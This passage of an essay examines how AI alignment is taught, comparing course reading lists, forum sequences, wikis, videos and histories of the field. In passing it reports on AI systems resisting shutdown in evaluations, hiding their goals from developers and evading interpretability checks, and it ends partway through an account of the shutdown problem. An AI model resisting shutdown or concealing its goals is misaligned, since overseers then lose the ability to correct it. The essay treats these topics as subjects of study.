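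As with copied exercises, lists derived from the same source should count only once, with extra weight for choices that the organisers made separately. Publication dates help a little in telling inherited readings from later additions. Of the five core works that MAIA shares with the Spring 2025 list, only the one on specification gaming is old enough to come from Ngo's original curriculum. The other four came out in 2024, so somebody must have added them later.

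But all four could still have a common source. One organiser may have added them to a list that others copied, or the groups may have taken them from a later version of BlueDot's course. TAISI's near-copy has a week on "robustness unlearning and control", which suggests that BlueDot was teaching control by then. The overlap therefore reflects between zero and four independent choices.

The correction makes the low scores more informative. BlueDot's present course replaced the one Ngo started, and MAIA's is called AI Safety Fundamentals, so these two probably also share an origin. That should increase their overlap, yet they share only one core reading out of 32. A reading list by a teacher with no connection to either course might overlap even less.

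University courses ought to be more independent, but they are not completely separate from the student groups. Chooi, Siwek and Wang took Barak's course and wrote about its first week, and one of them helps run AISST. Barak presumably didn't need a student group's help to decide what to teach, but his students, AISST members and people who take MAIA's course often know each other and recommend readings to each other.

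Similar teaching materials can mislead us about what specialists think. American sociology textbooks published between 1998 and 2004 kept organising the subject around the same three theoretical approaches, although this was at odds with mainstream sociology. The textbook market rewarded authors and publishers for keeping to the familiar outline.

### How much do textbooks in other fields share?

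A Jaccard index of 0.03 sounds very low, but we need something to compare it with. The best available counts are of the terms and concepts that introductory textbooks in psychology and sociology share. Because these counts don't cover readings, the comparison can only be rough.

Proctor and Williams (2006), in *Frequently Cited Concepts in Current Introduction to Psychology Textbooks*, combined the glossaries of 33 textbooks and found 4,902 concepts after merging synonyms and abbreviations. Only 428 of these, about 9 per cent, were in at least half of the books. 33 concepts, including classical conditioning, cognitive dissonance, schizophrenia and working memory, were in all of them.

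The figure of 33 makes psychology look more divided than it is. Suppose that each author has a 97 per cent chance of including a certain concept, and that they decide independently. The chance that all 33 include it is

0.97³³ ≈ 0.37

So a concept that nearly everyone teaches would usually be missing from at least one glossary. The word "psychology" was missing from one, and "memory" was in only 73 per cent of them. All of these textbooks surely cover memory, but some authors didn't think the word needed a definition. Comparing glossaries therefore understates how much textbooks have in common, much as comparing titles understates how much reading lists do.

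The figure of 428 core concepts is more useful. Proctor and Williams cite earlier research in which most textbooks covered between 60 and 80 per cent of the core concepts, and the best covered 87.5 per cent. A student could therefore pick up almost any introductory psychology textbook and meet most of the core. They also note that the books had similar or identical chapter titles in much the same order, but that the terms within the chapters differed considerably. Alignment courses also have similar headings, but they don't yet have a comparable set of core concepts.

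A smaller comparison also suggests variety in psychology. *Identifying Core Concepts in Introductory Psychology* reports 5,148 terms from six textbooks, of which 2,742 were different, so the average term appeared in fewer than two of the six. *What's Hot in Psychology Today?* (2025) notes that teachers still have no universally agreed list of key terms.

Sociology textbooks have even less in common. In *The Sociological Core* (2004), Keith and Ender compared introductory textbooks from two decades between 1940 and 2000 and found that the books shared fewer than 3 per cent of their concepts. The number of concepts that only one book introduced had not fallen between the two decades. As in psychology, the books had similar structures, but Keith and Ender found little agreement on the concepts used to describe the subject. In *Sociology and a General Understanding of Social Life* (2004), they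 and Theodore Wagenaar concluded that sociology had not presented students with a common framework resembling a core.

We can apply Proctor and Williams's measure to the three alignment lists. They contain 145 different works, including optional readings. Twenty-six of these, or 18 per cent, are on at least two of the lists. Only Cotra's essay and "Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers" are on all three.

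This is weak evidence that alignment is twice as settled as psychology, because with three lists "at least half" means only two, and MAIA and the Spring 2025 list alone account for 21 of the 26. The overlap between BlueDot and MAIA is 5 per cent. A fairer test would use the glossaries of the alignment textbooks. Terms such as "reward hacking" would probably recur there much more often than any particular paper does on the reading lists.

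Psychology and sociology also set a low standard for comparison, since Kuhn doubted whether fields like these had paradigms. Even if alignment reading lists overlapped about as much as sociology's, that would not show that alignment has a settled canon. A count of the overlap between physics or chemistry textbooks would be more useful, especially if it compared worked problems.

### Sharing readings without sharing conclusions

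Some compilers tell their students not to take the readings on trust. Ngo wrote his warning about consensus for people who had finished his introductory course, and he tells them to develop their own views on whether the techniques in *Alignment 201* could plausibly scale up to help align AGI. In a settled science, a teacher would normally expect students at this stage to accept the standard methods and use them.

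MAIA's organisers build disagreement into the readings. The week on interpretability starts with a piece by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on why people need to understand what goes on inside models. It ends with Neel Nanda's argument that interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI and should be only one safeguard among several. Students have to give the strongest case for and against relying on interpretability.

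BlueDot does something similar on a smaller scale. One of its core readings on evaluations is about whether models that resisted shutdown were trying to preserve themselves or had received ambiguous instructions. 80,000 Hours includes an essay by Ege Erdil among its essential readings because it is one of the most influential arguments against expecting AGI within a decade.

Many AI experts outside alignment don't know the concepts that these courses teach. Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the subject of a core reading in MAIA's week on threat models. Yet 78 per cent agreed or strongly agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

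At least 57 per cent of the experts agreed about the risks without having heard of instrumental convergence, even if everyone who had heard of it was among the 78 per cent who agreed. They may have known the idea under another name, or have been thinking of different risks, such as misuse. Either way, people can accept the conclusion of the standard argument taught in alignment courses without having learned the argument. If alignment has a canon, the group that knows it is much smaller than AI researchers in general.

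Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with concepts like this one, and suggests that explanations of AI safety should begin with the basic concepts. That may be good advice, but the survey can't show whether learning the concepts makes people more concerned, because experts who weren't worried to begin with would have had little reason to read about them.

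## Do forum sequences, wikis and videos form a canon of their own?

Many people in alignment learned the field's vocabulary from forum posts, wikis and videos, before or instead of taking a course. These materials are something like a canon for one community, whose members use the same terms and stories even when they disagree about what follows from them. Researchers outside that community often know some of the terms without having read the posts.

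### Sequences of forum posts

A sequence is a series of posts meant to be read in order. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Sequences, several hundred essays on reasoning, science and AI that he wrote mostly between 2006 and 2009. He published them first on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong, the forum he founded, and an edited e-book followed in 2015. In one essay, a machine brings about whatever outcome you describe. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you ask the machine to move her as far as possible from the building's center. It does this by exploding the gas main, which kills her and throws her body clear of the building.

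The Alignment Forum is a smaller site connected to LessWrong, whose moderators decide who can post there directly. According to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, a beta version appeared on 10 July 2018 and the full site opened on 29 October. Its founders wanted a site where leading researchers could discuss new ideas and newcomers could learn the field. They opened it with three sequences meant as introductions.

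*Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, is about agents that are part of the world they reason about. A chess program can treat the board as separate from itself, but a robot planning repairs to its own computer has to include itself in its model of the world.

In *Iterated Amplification*, Paul Christiano proposes a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge. A person splits a hard question among, say, ten copies of a weak assistant and combines their answers. Developers then train a new assistant to produce the combined answer by itself. After three rounds, one answer represents 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 small steps, and a mistake in any of them might spoil it.

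*Value Learning*, which Rohin Shah compiled, examines whether a machine could work out what people want by watching them. Stuart Armstrong points out that someone who loses every game of chess may want to win and play terribly, or want to lose and play perfectly. An action that maximises a reward R also minimises −R, so we can't tell from behaviour alone which goal the person has. We also need to know what kinds of mistakes people make.

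Evan Hubinger and colleagues released *Risks from Learned Optimization* in 2019 as both a sequence and a paper. Ngo calls it the original presentation of the inner alignment problem. It describes the risk that training will produce a system that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own.

In Fleck's terms, these sequences are somewhere between journal science and a handbook, since their authors were introducing a subject while doing research on it. They mostly have no exercises. One exception is a set by Garrabrant on fixed points, which Ngo suggested as a project for students interested in agent foundations. An early problem has a row of blue and green dots, with a blue dot at the left end and a green one at the right. The student has to show that the number of neighbouring pairs with different colours is odd. The colour changes at each such pair, and an even number of changes would make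 the last dot blue, so the number must be odd.

Later problems use the same idea to prove that certain functions have a fixed point, a value x for which

f(x) = x

An agent that predicts its own behaviour needs a prediction that stays true after the agent has taken it into account. The exercises resemble Kuhn's exemplars because a beginner can check the first answer and then meets the same idea in harder cases. It is much less clear that they help anyone align an AI system.

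### Arbital and AISafety.info

Arbital's founders hoped it would become the successor to Wikipedia, but the project ended in 2017. By then Yudkowsky had written about a quarter of a million words for it, mostly on alignment. In the site's last years, nobody could register a new account, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. In February 2025 the LessWrong team moved the public pages to its own site, as *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* explains.

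The pages had no set reading order, so the team picked about twenty that seemed most engaging and valuable, then arranged them for beginners. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* says the team chose the order by its own taste and with help from paid test readers. Anyone who starts at the top should meet the main prerequisites before needing them. One page is about "mild optimization". A system with this property, asked to paint one car pink, paints the car and stops, whereas a more extreme optimiser might fill galaxies with pink cars. Neither Yudkowsky nor the Machine Intelligence Research Institute endorsed the selection.

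AISafety.info is a question-and-answer site that Robert Miles started under the name Stampy. When it soft-launched in 2023, it had 280 answers online and hundreds more in draft, according to *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*. Small teams of paid editors had worked on the answers for two three-month periods, with help from volunteers. The site was getting 15,000 to 20,000 visitors a month. Its draft statement of aims commits it to reflecting the views of AI safety researchers in general and representing all the major positions where they substantially disagree.

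Stampy's AI Safety Info is now close to shutting down. *Keep Stampy Alive*, its appeal for $40,000, says that the site normally costs about $12,000 a month to run and that a skeleton crew has cut this to $6,000. By May 2026 the appeal had raised $395, enough for about two days at the reduced rate. Unlike a printed textbook, which stays in libraries after its author stops working on it, a wiki needs continued funding to stay available.

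### Videos and a podcast

Miles has explained alignment since 2017 on his YouTube channel, which has well over 100,000 subscribers. Rational Animations, which began in 2021 and has several hundred thousand subscribers, makes cartoons from research results and essays, including some of Yudkowsky's. Both channels have to choose ideas that a general audience can follow in a few minutes, which favours stories about machines that do what people ask for rather than what they want.

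Some of these videos have become course material. BlueDot's two core items on specification gaming and RLHF are Rational Animations cartoons, "How AI Can Turn Your Wishes Against You" and the one about GPT-2. In his 2022 list, Ngo recommends a video by Miles as an easier introduction to *Risks from Learned Optimization*.

The AXRP podcast, which Daniel Filan started in 2020, has a much smaller and more specialised audience. Filan interviews one researcher at length about a piece of work and publishes a transcript. He usually asks for definitions and restates the guest's assumptions so that the guest can correct them, as a good teacher would. But he chooses guests to follow current research, and a beginner would have to work out which episode to hear first.

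### Who decides what counts as basic?

LessWrong users vote on posts, and votes from people whose own writing has scored well count for more. Moderators also "curate" posts they think deserve a wider audience. Since 2019 the site has held an annual review, in which users nominate posts that are at least a year old, review them and vote again, after the excitement has worn off. Users also tag posts by topic, so readers can find all the posts tagged with corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it).

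The wiki has its own "likes", which determine the order of pages on its list of concepts. A page can have several versions by different authors, and the best-liked version sets the page's rank. If one version has a score of 30 and an alternative has 50, the page appears above another page with a score of 40.

When the Arbital pages arrived, one reader complained that the page on rationality quotes was hard to find. It had 136 tagged posts but no likes. A member of the LessWrong team replied that much of the current score on these pages came from him and one colleague, who had gone through the list, and that he hadn't particularly wanted to promote that page. The ranking therefore largely reflected two people's taste rather than a broad vote.

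None of this is peer review, in which an editor asks a few specialists to look for mistakes before publication. Forum readers vote afterwards. They may be rewarding a post for being clear, funny or agreeable, and nobody has to check the argument. But a forum post can get dozens of public objections in a day, whereas journal referees usually write in private. The annual review also lets voters judge how well a post has held up, which referees can't do before publication, but the voters still come from the same forum.

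Votes are also weak evidence of what someone should learn first. A textbook writer has to decide this, and the editors of the Arbital selection did too. Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List* has four weeks of core readings, each taking less than eight hours. It uses a different standard, since its compiler chose ideas "regularly used by me and my coworkers". This modest claim fits Kuhn's view that a paradigm belongs to a group of people.

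### How much of this do formal courses assign?

The late-2022 version of Ngo's AGI Safety Fundamentals assigns 36 different core texts in its seven main weeks, including all three alternatives in the final week. Several texts appeared in more than one place, so a text counts here as a forum post if people mainly read it on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the related EA Forum.

| Type of text | Number | Share |
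|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | 8 | 22% |
| Blog posts and other web pages | 16 | 44% |
| Papers, books, lectures and other documents | 12 | 33% |

Two-thirds of the core readings were therefore forum or blog posts. Three of the eight forum posts began as a blog post, a talk and a research report, and leaving them out would reduce the forum share to 14 per cent. Half of the blog posts are short accounts of research papers, which Ngo assigned because they are quicker to read than the papers. If we count these accounts as papers, the share of informal readings falls to 44 per cent.

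Four of the eight forum posts are in the week on agent foundations and governance, and none is in the week on interpretability. All four Alignment Forum sequences are represented. *Embedded Agency* and *Value Learning* each supply a core reading, and the other two supply optional readings. Yudkowsky's Sequences are nearly absent. The closest reading is an optional essay from 2007, listed next to an Arbital page on general intelligence.

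In 2022, two of Ngo's 12 optional readings on interpretability were forum posts. MAIA's 2026 course lists 23 optional readings in its week on interpretability and evaluations, and only one of them, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's attack on the usual arguments for interpretability, is mainly known as a forum post. The comparison is rough, and the numbers are too small to establish a trend. MAIA still assigns "The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled", which appeared on the forum, as a core reading, and recommends Christiano's "My Research Methodology" in its last week.

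The more noticeable change is in who publishes the readings. MAIA labels 11 of the 23 as Anthropic's, including a short and a full version of the same study. Anthropic puts much of its research on its own websites, where readers don't vote on it and no outside editor has to approve it. If courses are moving away from forum posts, they are moving partly towards material that a company chose to publish about its own models.

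### A map of alignment writing in 2022

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, tried most thoroughly to describe the literature that such courses draw on. They collected articles from forums, blogs, wikis, books and transcripts, then focused on 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 preprints from arXiv. The number of articles per year grew from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022.

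To sort the articles, they used SPECTER, a language model designed for scientific papers. It turned each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, with similar articles getting similar lists. Forum posts often have no abstract, so their first few paragraphs served instead. A method called k-means then divided the articles into groups. It places a chosen number of centres, assigns every article to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats. The aim is to make this total small:

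Σ ‖xᵢ − μᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the position of article i, and μᵢ is the centre of its group. Adding more groups can always reduce the total, which reaches zero when every article has its own group, so someone has to decide when more groups stop being useful. Kirchner and colleagues chose five and acknowledged that the choice was partly subjective. They then named the groups by looking at who wrote the most in each, and checked the names against the most common words.

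| Group | Subject | Articles | Largest possible share by the top five authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | 29% |
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and theory | 988 | 45% |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | 13% |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics | 383 | 18% |
| Value alignment | Finding out and respecting human preferences | 670 | 25% |

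The sizes are approximate, because they add up to 3,201 but the two sources contained only 2,845 articles. The last column totals the articles by each group's five most prolific authors and may count joint articles twice. Even so, the difference between foundations and tool alignment is large. Armstrong alone had 154 articles in foundations, and a newcomer to that subject was mostly reading a handful of people.

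Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv, which matches where forum posts fall in Ngo's course. Kirchner and colleagues cautioned that articles in the same group might use different methods or belong to different research programmes. They knew that some researchers called the field pre-paradigmatic, but thought this might be a strength because people were still exploring.

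In their data, the number of arXiv papers seemed to drop sharply after 2019, probably because the bibliographies they had used were out of date. They trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers and ran it on arXiv's AI section, which added 4,621 papers. This reduced forum posts from 75 per cent of the two main sources to 29 per cent.

Given an alignment paper and another paper that alignment researchers had cited, the classifier scored the alignment paper higher only about three times in four, so some of the 4,621 papers were probably not about alignment by any definition. Still, the forum's place in the literature clearly depended on who compiled the bibliography.

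Researchers still use this map. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) adopts its five groups but notes that people also divide the field in other ways, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) cites the study. In March 2022, Kirchner and colleagues collected the forum posts they analysed, so the map is now mainly a record of alignment research before ChatGPT.

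### Do these materials do a textbook's job?

People who have read the same posts can argue without stopping to explain themselves. When Filan interviewed Quintin Pope about shard theory, which compares how AI systems and humans acquire values, Pope rejected the orthogonality thesis. He said people had arrived at it through introspection and ways of thinking that did not predict deep learning. Filan defined the thesis for listeners in one short sentence, and the discussion continued.

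Pope was arguing against a view that Yudkowsky defends, but he used the community's examples as well as its terms. To explain how human plans reflect human values, he said that a person planning to rescue somebody's mother from a burning building wouldn't think of blowing up the building so that her corpse comes flying out. This story comes from Yudkowsky's Sequences. Pope also described an experiment on breeding beetles that Yudkowsky had used to show how badly people predict evolution.

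This is good evidence of a common education, but the examples differ from the ones Kuhn had in mind. A student who knows the story of the burning building will recognise the same mistake in a badly chosen reward, but the story doesn't show how to write a better wish, and nobody can mark a student's attempt at one. Far fewer people know the fixed point exercises, which do have checkable answers.

The informal materials also fail to record what the field has finished with, which textbooks do well. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* says the field has "nearly no ratchet", meaning that progress doesn't stay in place. Researchers had no common knowledge of which projects people had abandoned or renamed, or why. The Arbital selection, for example, has a page about "context disasters", to which the editors had to add that people now call this misgeneralisation. Someone who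 learned the older term from Yudkowsky could miss later experiments on the same problem.

### Who reads them outside the community?

Alignment is easy to study without reading the forum. *Position* (2024), a survey of alignment between humans and AI, started from 34,190 papers, mostly from conferences on machine learning, language processing and human–computer interaction. It lists no forum among its sources. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* picks four "canonical" papers on value alignment, using expert judgement and a threshold of 1,000 citations. All four are research papers from 2017 to 2022 about training models on human preferences or instructions.

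A citation threshold makes it hard for a forum post to qualify, because academics tend to cite papers. The two canons also overlap. Ngo's 2022 course assigned blog versions of two of the four papers as core readings and part of a third as an optional one. His students would have known most of the academic canon as well as *Embedded Agency*. Field's survey of AI experts suggests that many people who learned about alignment from the academic papers have never come across *Embedded Agency*.

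Some students look for an alternative. In *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, a student on Barak's Harvard course says she took it to get a "more academically grounded perspective". She and her classmates then posted their notes on LessWrong.

Alignment researchers still use informal sources. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites a short forum entry, several posts from Anthropic's alignment blog and a 1962 RAND Corporation memorandum. Some ideas from such sources may also have reached governments. LessWrong's operator, Lightcone Infrastructure, quotes Matt Clifford, who helped prepare Britain's 2023 AI summit, as saying that the list of risks people wanted to discuss was extremely similar to what he would expect in a LessWrong post. Lightcone quoted him while raising money, and Clifford added that he didn't know how much of the similarity was due to the forum.

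Most researchers haven't read the posts, but that doesn't settle the question, since physicists don't need to read Newton either. The comparison would hold if other researchers had learned the forum's ideas through courses and books, with problems to solve. Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course for 2026–27, is an early example. It covers instrumental goals, power-seeking and corrigibility in the same week as utility theory and causal models of incentives. Its suggested readings are Iliad's curriculum, Hendrycks's textbook and lecture notes from three universities. A student could finish the course knowing what corrigibility means, and perhaps able to prove something about it, without having seen Arbital.

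## What history do the teaching materials tell, and what have they dropped?

A student who learns about corrigibility in a graduate course won't find out who first worried about it unless the lecturer teaches some history. Kuhn expected the history in science textbooks to be brief and wrong, because it would make earlier thinkers seem to have worked on the textbook's own problems. Alignment writers also present earlier thinkers this way, but they disagree about who those thinkers were.

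### Wiener and Good in modern words

Short histories of alignment often begin with Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he warned that if we use a machine whose operation we cannot effectively interfere with, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) credits this article with starting the concern. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) says more cautiously that Wiener "articulated a version of this challenge".

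People usually shorten Wiener's sentence. In the full version, we can't interfere with the machine because it acts so fast and irrevocably that we lack the information to stop it in time. So Wiener worried about speed as well as purpose. But he also imagined a machine that plans a war and wins on points at the cost of national survival. That is very close to what a teacher would now call reward misspecification, so he has a better claim to be a founder of the field than Galileo had to Newton's law.

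Later writers still recast Wiener's warnings in modern terms. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of AI risks by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, describes Wiener as worrying that the machine's purpose might not be "aligned with actual human preferences", which is how Russell would put it. *Historical Roots (1950–2015)*, a chapter of an online book, describes Wiener's contribution using Bostrom's term, "control problem". An essay published by Urbanomic connects the same warnings to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

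The teaching materials leave out more of what the British mathematician I. J. Good thought. In 1965 he described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design even better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". *TASRA* credits him with pointing out the threat of losing control through such an explosion. Good did add the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it, but his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In 1998 he wrote that "survival" should perhaps have been "extinction". Students who read only the famous passage could easily think he had been warning against such machines since 1965.

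### Where each book begins

Bostrom's first chapter starts with the growth of the world economy, quotes Good, and describes decades in which AI researchers promised too much. He points out that the pioneers, who expected human-level AI fairly soon, mostly didn't ask what would come after it. He also avoids the word "singularity" because of its techno-utopian connotations.

Wiener matters more to Russell's history than to Bostrom's, because *Human Compatible* presents the history of AI as the history of one mistake, which is giving machines fixed objectives. In Russell's account, Wiener saw the danger after watching Arthur Samuel's draughts program learn to beat its creator. Russell also quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would eventually take control. Because Russell thinks most present methods repeat the mistake, his history progresses from a few early warnings to his own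 proposal rather than to those methods.

Christian's *The Alignment Problem* begins with Walter Pitts, who as a boy hid from bullies in a Detroit library, according to Books That Slay's *The Alignment Problem Summary and Analysis*. In 1943 Pitts and Warren McCulloch described nerve cells as simple logical devices, an ancestor of today's neural networks. Because the work of psychologists such as Edward Thorndike, who timed cats as they learned to escape from boxes, led towards reinforcement learning, Christian also writes about them at length. Of these books, his comes closest to the kind of history Kuhn described, but it is mainly a history of machine learning.

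LaCroix also starts with a brief history of AI. He leaves superintelligence, Bostrom's subject, to an appendix after the conclusion. This order suits LaCroix's aim, as Nyrup describes it, of separating superintelligence from the book's main subject.

Hendrycks tells the history of AI in general and takes many of his ideas about safety from people who studied accidents in other industries, such as Charles Perrow and Nancy Leveson. Grey and colleagues open the *AI Safety Atlas* with a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and then turn to current trends, all before introducing any of the field's founders.

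Accounts differ on which earlier ideas lie behind the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues. The paper named five problems, including negative side effects, reward hacking and scalable oversight, and illustrated them with a cleaning robot. Amodei and colleagues said that people could discuss such accidents productively without invoking superintelligence. Yet *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* links side effects to Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips, and reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive machines. The *Historical Roots* timeline ends with *Concrete Problems* and leaves out Yudkowsky.

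The links to Bostrom and Yudkowsky are reasonable, since Amodei and colleagues knew their work. But the links make the paper seem to continue an argument that it was meant to do without. The alignment books therefore show the bias Kuhn described, but they tell different histories. If they were introducing students to a single tradition, we would expect more of the same names to appear in them.

### A scholarly history that also tells of progress

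*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) is the most scholarly account. It divides the history into speculation before 2000, more formal work up to Bostrom's 2014 book, and a growing number of experiments since then. Its section on early ideas covers Turing and Good but not Wiener, the founder textbook writers favour.

Burden et al. include some less respectable predecessors. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the idea of the singularity in a 1993 essay that mentioned human extinction, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted it for 2045 and welcomed it. The astronomer Martin Rees placed both men at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. Neither man appears in *TASRA*'s short history or the *Historical Roots* timeline, and an author who wants scientists to take alignment seriously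 has an obvious reason to prefer Wiener to them.

Yudkowsky's early career also doesn't fit a simple history. Burden et al. report that he founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build advanced AI. It later changed its aim to making such AI safe, though the exact date seems unclear, and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky considers most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete.

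Even so, Burden et al. say their chapter shows the field "maturing from pure speculation into a rigorous, academic discipline". This affects how they treat criticism. For example, Ben Garfinkel questioned the argument that AI systems will seek power because most possible goals would lead them to. In his analogy, a plane has 100 windows, and only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of open and closed windows has them all closed, but engineers choose that one. Similarly, we can't predict which AI design developers will build by counting the dangerous ones.

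Burden et al. take this objection seriously, but reply that developers may have trouble noticing a system that hides its goals, and conclude that the original argument is still plausible. They reach similar conclusions about the other objections they consider, and think this scrutiny has strengthened the case for existential risk. They may be right, but a critic could describe the same history as a series of retreats, from a sudden superintelligence with a fixed goal to much vaguer scenarios.

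### Ideas that moved or disappeared

We can check what happened to older ideas more easily than who deserves credit for them, because some old courses are still online.

| Idea | Where people taught it | When it left | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Bostrom's book | Absent from Ngo's 2022 course | Postponed by its inventor |
| Oracles, genies and tools | Bostrom's book | Absent from the 2022 readings | Partly absorbed into measures of autonomy |
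| Assistance games | Russell's books; optional in the 2022 course | Never a core reading there | Criticised, and neglected outside Russell's books |
| Iterated amplification | Core in 2022 | Still in the *Atlas* | Absorbed into scalable oversight |
| Shard theory | Forum posts | Never had its own unit | Mostly neglected |
| Agent foundations | The 2022 and 2023 courses | By June 2024 | Postponed for specialists |

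In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as an answer to whose values a powerful AI should follow. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. Burden et al. ask how much agreement this requires. If nine people in ten would come to want something and the tenth would hate it, the AI can't determine what to do from the definition alone.

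Nobody refuted the idea, but Yudkowsky himself came to think it far too ambitious for a first attempt at advanced AI, and said so in "AGI Ruin", an optional reading on Ngo's 2022 course. Some researchers have since asked a more modest version of the question. Anthropic, for example, has asked members of the public to help write the principles for a model, using their present opinions rather than idealised ones.

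Bostrom classified superintelligences by how people would use them. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, a sovereign pursues a broad aim without further orders, and a tool has no goals of its own. Ngo's 2022 course assigned a different chapter of Bostrom's book. The categories fit today's systems badly because one language model can answer a question, carry out an instruction and then work by itself for hours. Grey and colleagues measure autonomy on a continuous scale instead. Burden et al. cite an argument against relying on tools, Gwern Branwen's claim that systems with goals will be better at profitable work such as trading shares, so companies will want to build them.

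In an assistance game, a human and a robot both try to get what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. The human therefore has a reason to teach, for example by doing a job slowly so that the robot can follow. Ngo listed the original paper as further reading but objected that the method needs "implausibly accurate models" of how people fall short of rationality. The robot that sells its owner's piano showed that this criticism is serious, though it doesn't refute the method. Meanwhile, developers had found that RLHF worked on language models, which gave teachers a working method to explain instead.

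Iterated amplification is the best example of an idea that survived under another name. Ngo called the week on it "Decomposing tasks for better supervision" in 2022. The corresponding unit in BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* was "Task decomposition for scalable oversight", and by March 2024 the session was just "Scalable oversight". Grey and colleagues present iterated amplification as a theoretical framework and describe debate and weak-to-strong generalisation as more practical. Kuhn expected textbooks to treat old approaches this way, as early versions of current ones.

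Shard theory began on the forums around 2022 and never became a standard part of these courses. According to the theory, a trained system has many context-dependent influences on its behaviour rather than one goal, much as hunger affects what a person does before lunch but has little effect afterwards. Alex Turner, one of its founders, and his colleagues later studied a network that guides a mouse through mazes. They made the mouse largely ignore the cheese in the maze by subtracting one pattern from the network's internal activity. Teachers now cover this technique, called steering, as part of interpretability, and a student can learn it without hearing of shard theory.

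### How agent foundations left the course

Agent foundations got more teaching time shortly before it disappeared. In Ngo's 2022 course, the core readings on agent foundations took 25 to 30 minutes, about a quarter of the reading for a week that also covered governance and careers. Students read about embedded agency and then chose one of three short pieces, including one on logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. For instance, before anyone calculates the millionth digit of pi, it seems reasonable to give a one in ten chance that it is a 7.

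In 2023 agent foundations had its own unit, with 100 minutes of core resources. BlueDot Impact's *Agent foundations* lists seven of these, starting with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate. The five optional readings were the same as in 2022. The unit wasn't compulsory. Reynolds, who led a group that year, wrote that governance was the default topic for the week and agent foundations the alternative. His group chose agent foundations, although he would have preferred governance.

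BlueDot didn't run the course again until March 2024. By June, agent foundations was on a list of areas the course did not cover. It had probably been dropped by March, since BlueDot's account of what changed between the two runs doesn't mention removing it. It hasn't returned as a unit in the current *Technical AI Safety* course, judging by a graduate's outline in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*.

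### An open omission and a silent removal

BlueDot Impact's June 2024 note introduces each area missing from the course and suggests further reading. The areas are shard theory, agent foundations and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goal from their behaviour. The only reason BlueDot Impact gives for leaving them out is that an eight-week course can't cover everything. It kept the note almost unchanged in October.

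BlueDot named the ideas it had dropped, which seems to count against Kuhn's view that textbook authors had little reason to give space to discarded ideas. It even described agent foundations as, in some ways, "the basic science of alignment", a kind of description that chemists would have been unlikely to give phlogiston after they stopped teaching it.

But the note doesn't mention that the course used to have a unit on agent foundations, and neither do BlueDot's reviews of its own teaching. *June 2024 alignment course updates* (BlueDot Impact, 2024) explains at some length why the course gained a session on robustness, unlearning and control, and *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) goes through the ratings for that spring's readings. BlueDot was open about what the course left out, but students had to find the older versions to learn that anything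 had been removed.

The note may also have had few readers. Jones reports that most further resources rarely had more than 20 readers among the participants, though some may not have recorded their reading. An idea can therefore be easy to find on a course's website and still be unknown to most of the course's graduates.

This removal differs from the kind Kuhn described, which follows a revolution. Alignment researchers had not solved the problems of agent foundations or agreed to abandon them. The episode supports Kuhn's view that teaching hides a field's past, but it is not evidence that the field has had a revolution.

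### Did BlueDot drop it too soon?

People who want agent foundations back can quote BlueDot, which warns in its own note that future AI systems may not resemble today's neural networks and admits that the field has no agreed definition of alignment. Both are good reasons to teach some theory. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports a related complaint from a facilitator on the next run of the course, who said that the techniques on the course didn't help people understand how to address the fundamental problems of alignment.

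The shutdown problem is a good example of what students miss. Burden et al. describe work by Nate Soares and colleagues on how much value a machine should place on being switched off. A machine that values it too little will resist, and one that values it too much will try to get someone to press the off button. The obvious solution, making the machine indifferent, also fails.

Suppose a machine can choose a safe plan worth 7 or a gamble with an equal chance of 10 or 2. The gamble is worth

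0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6

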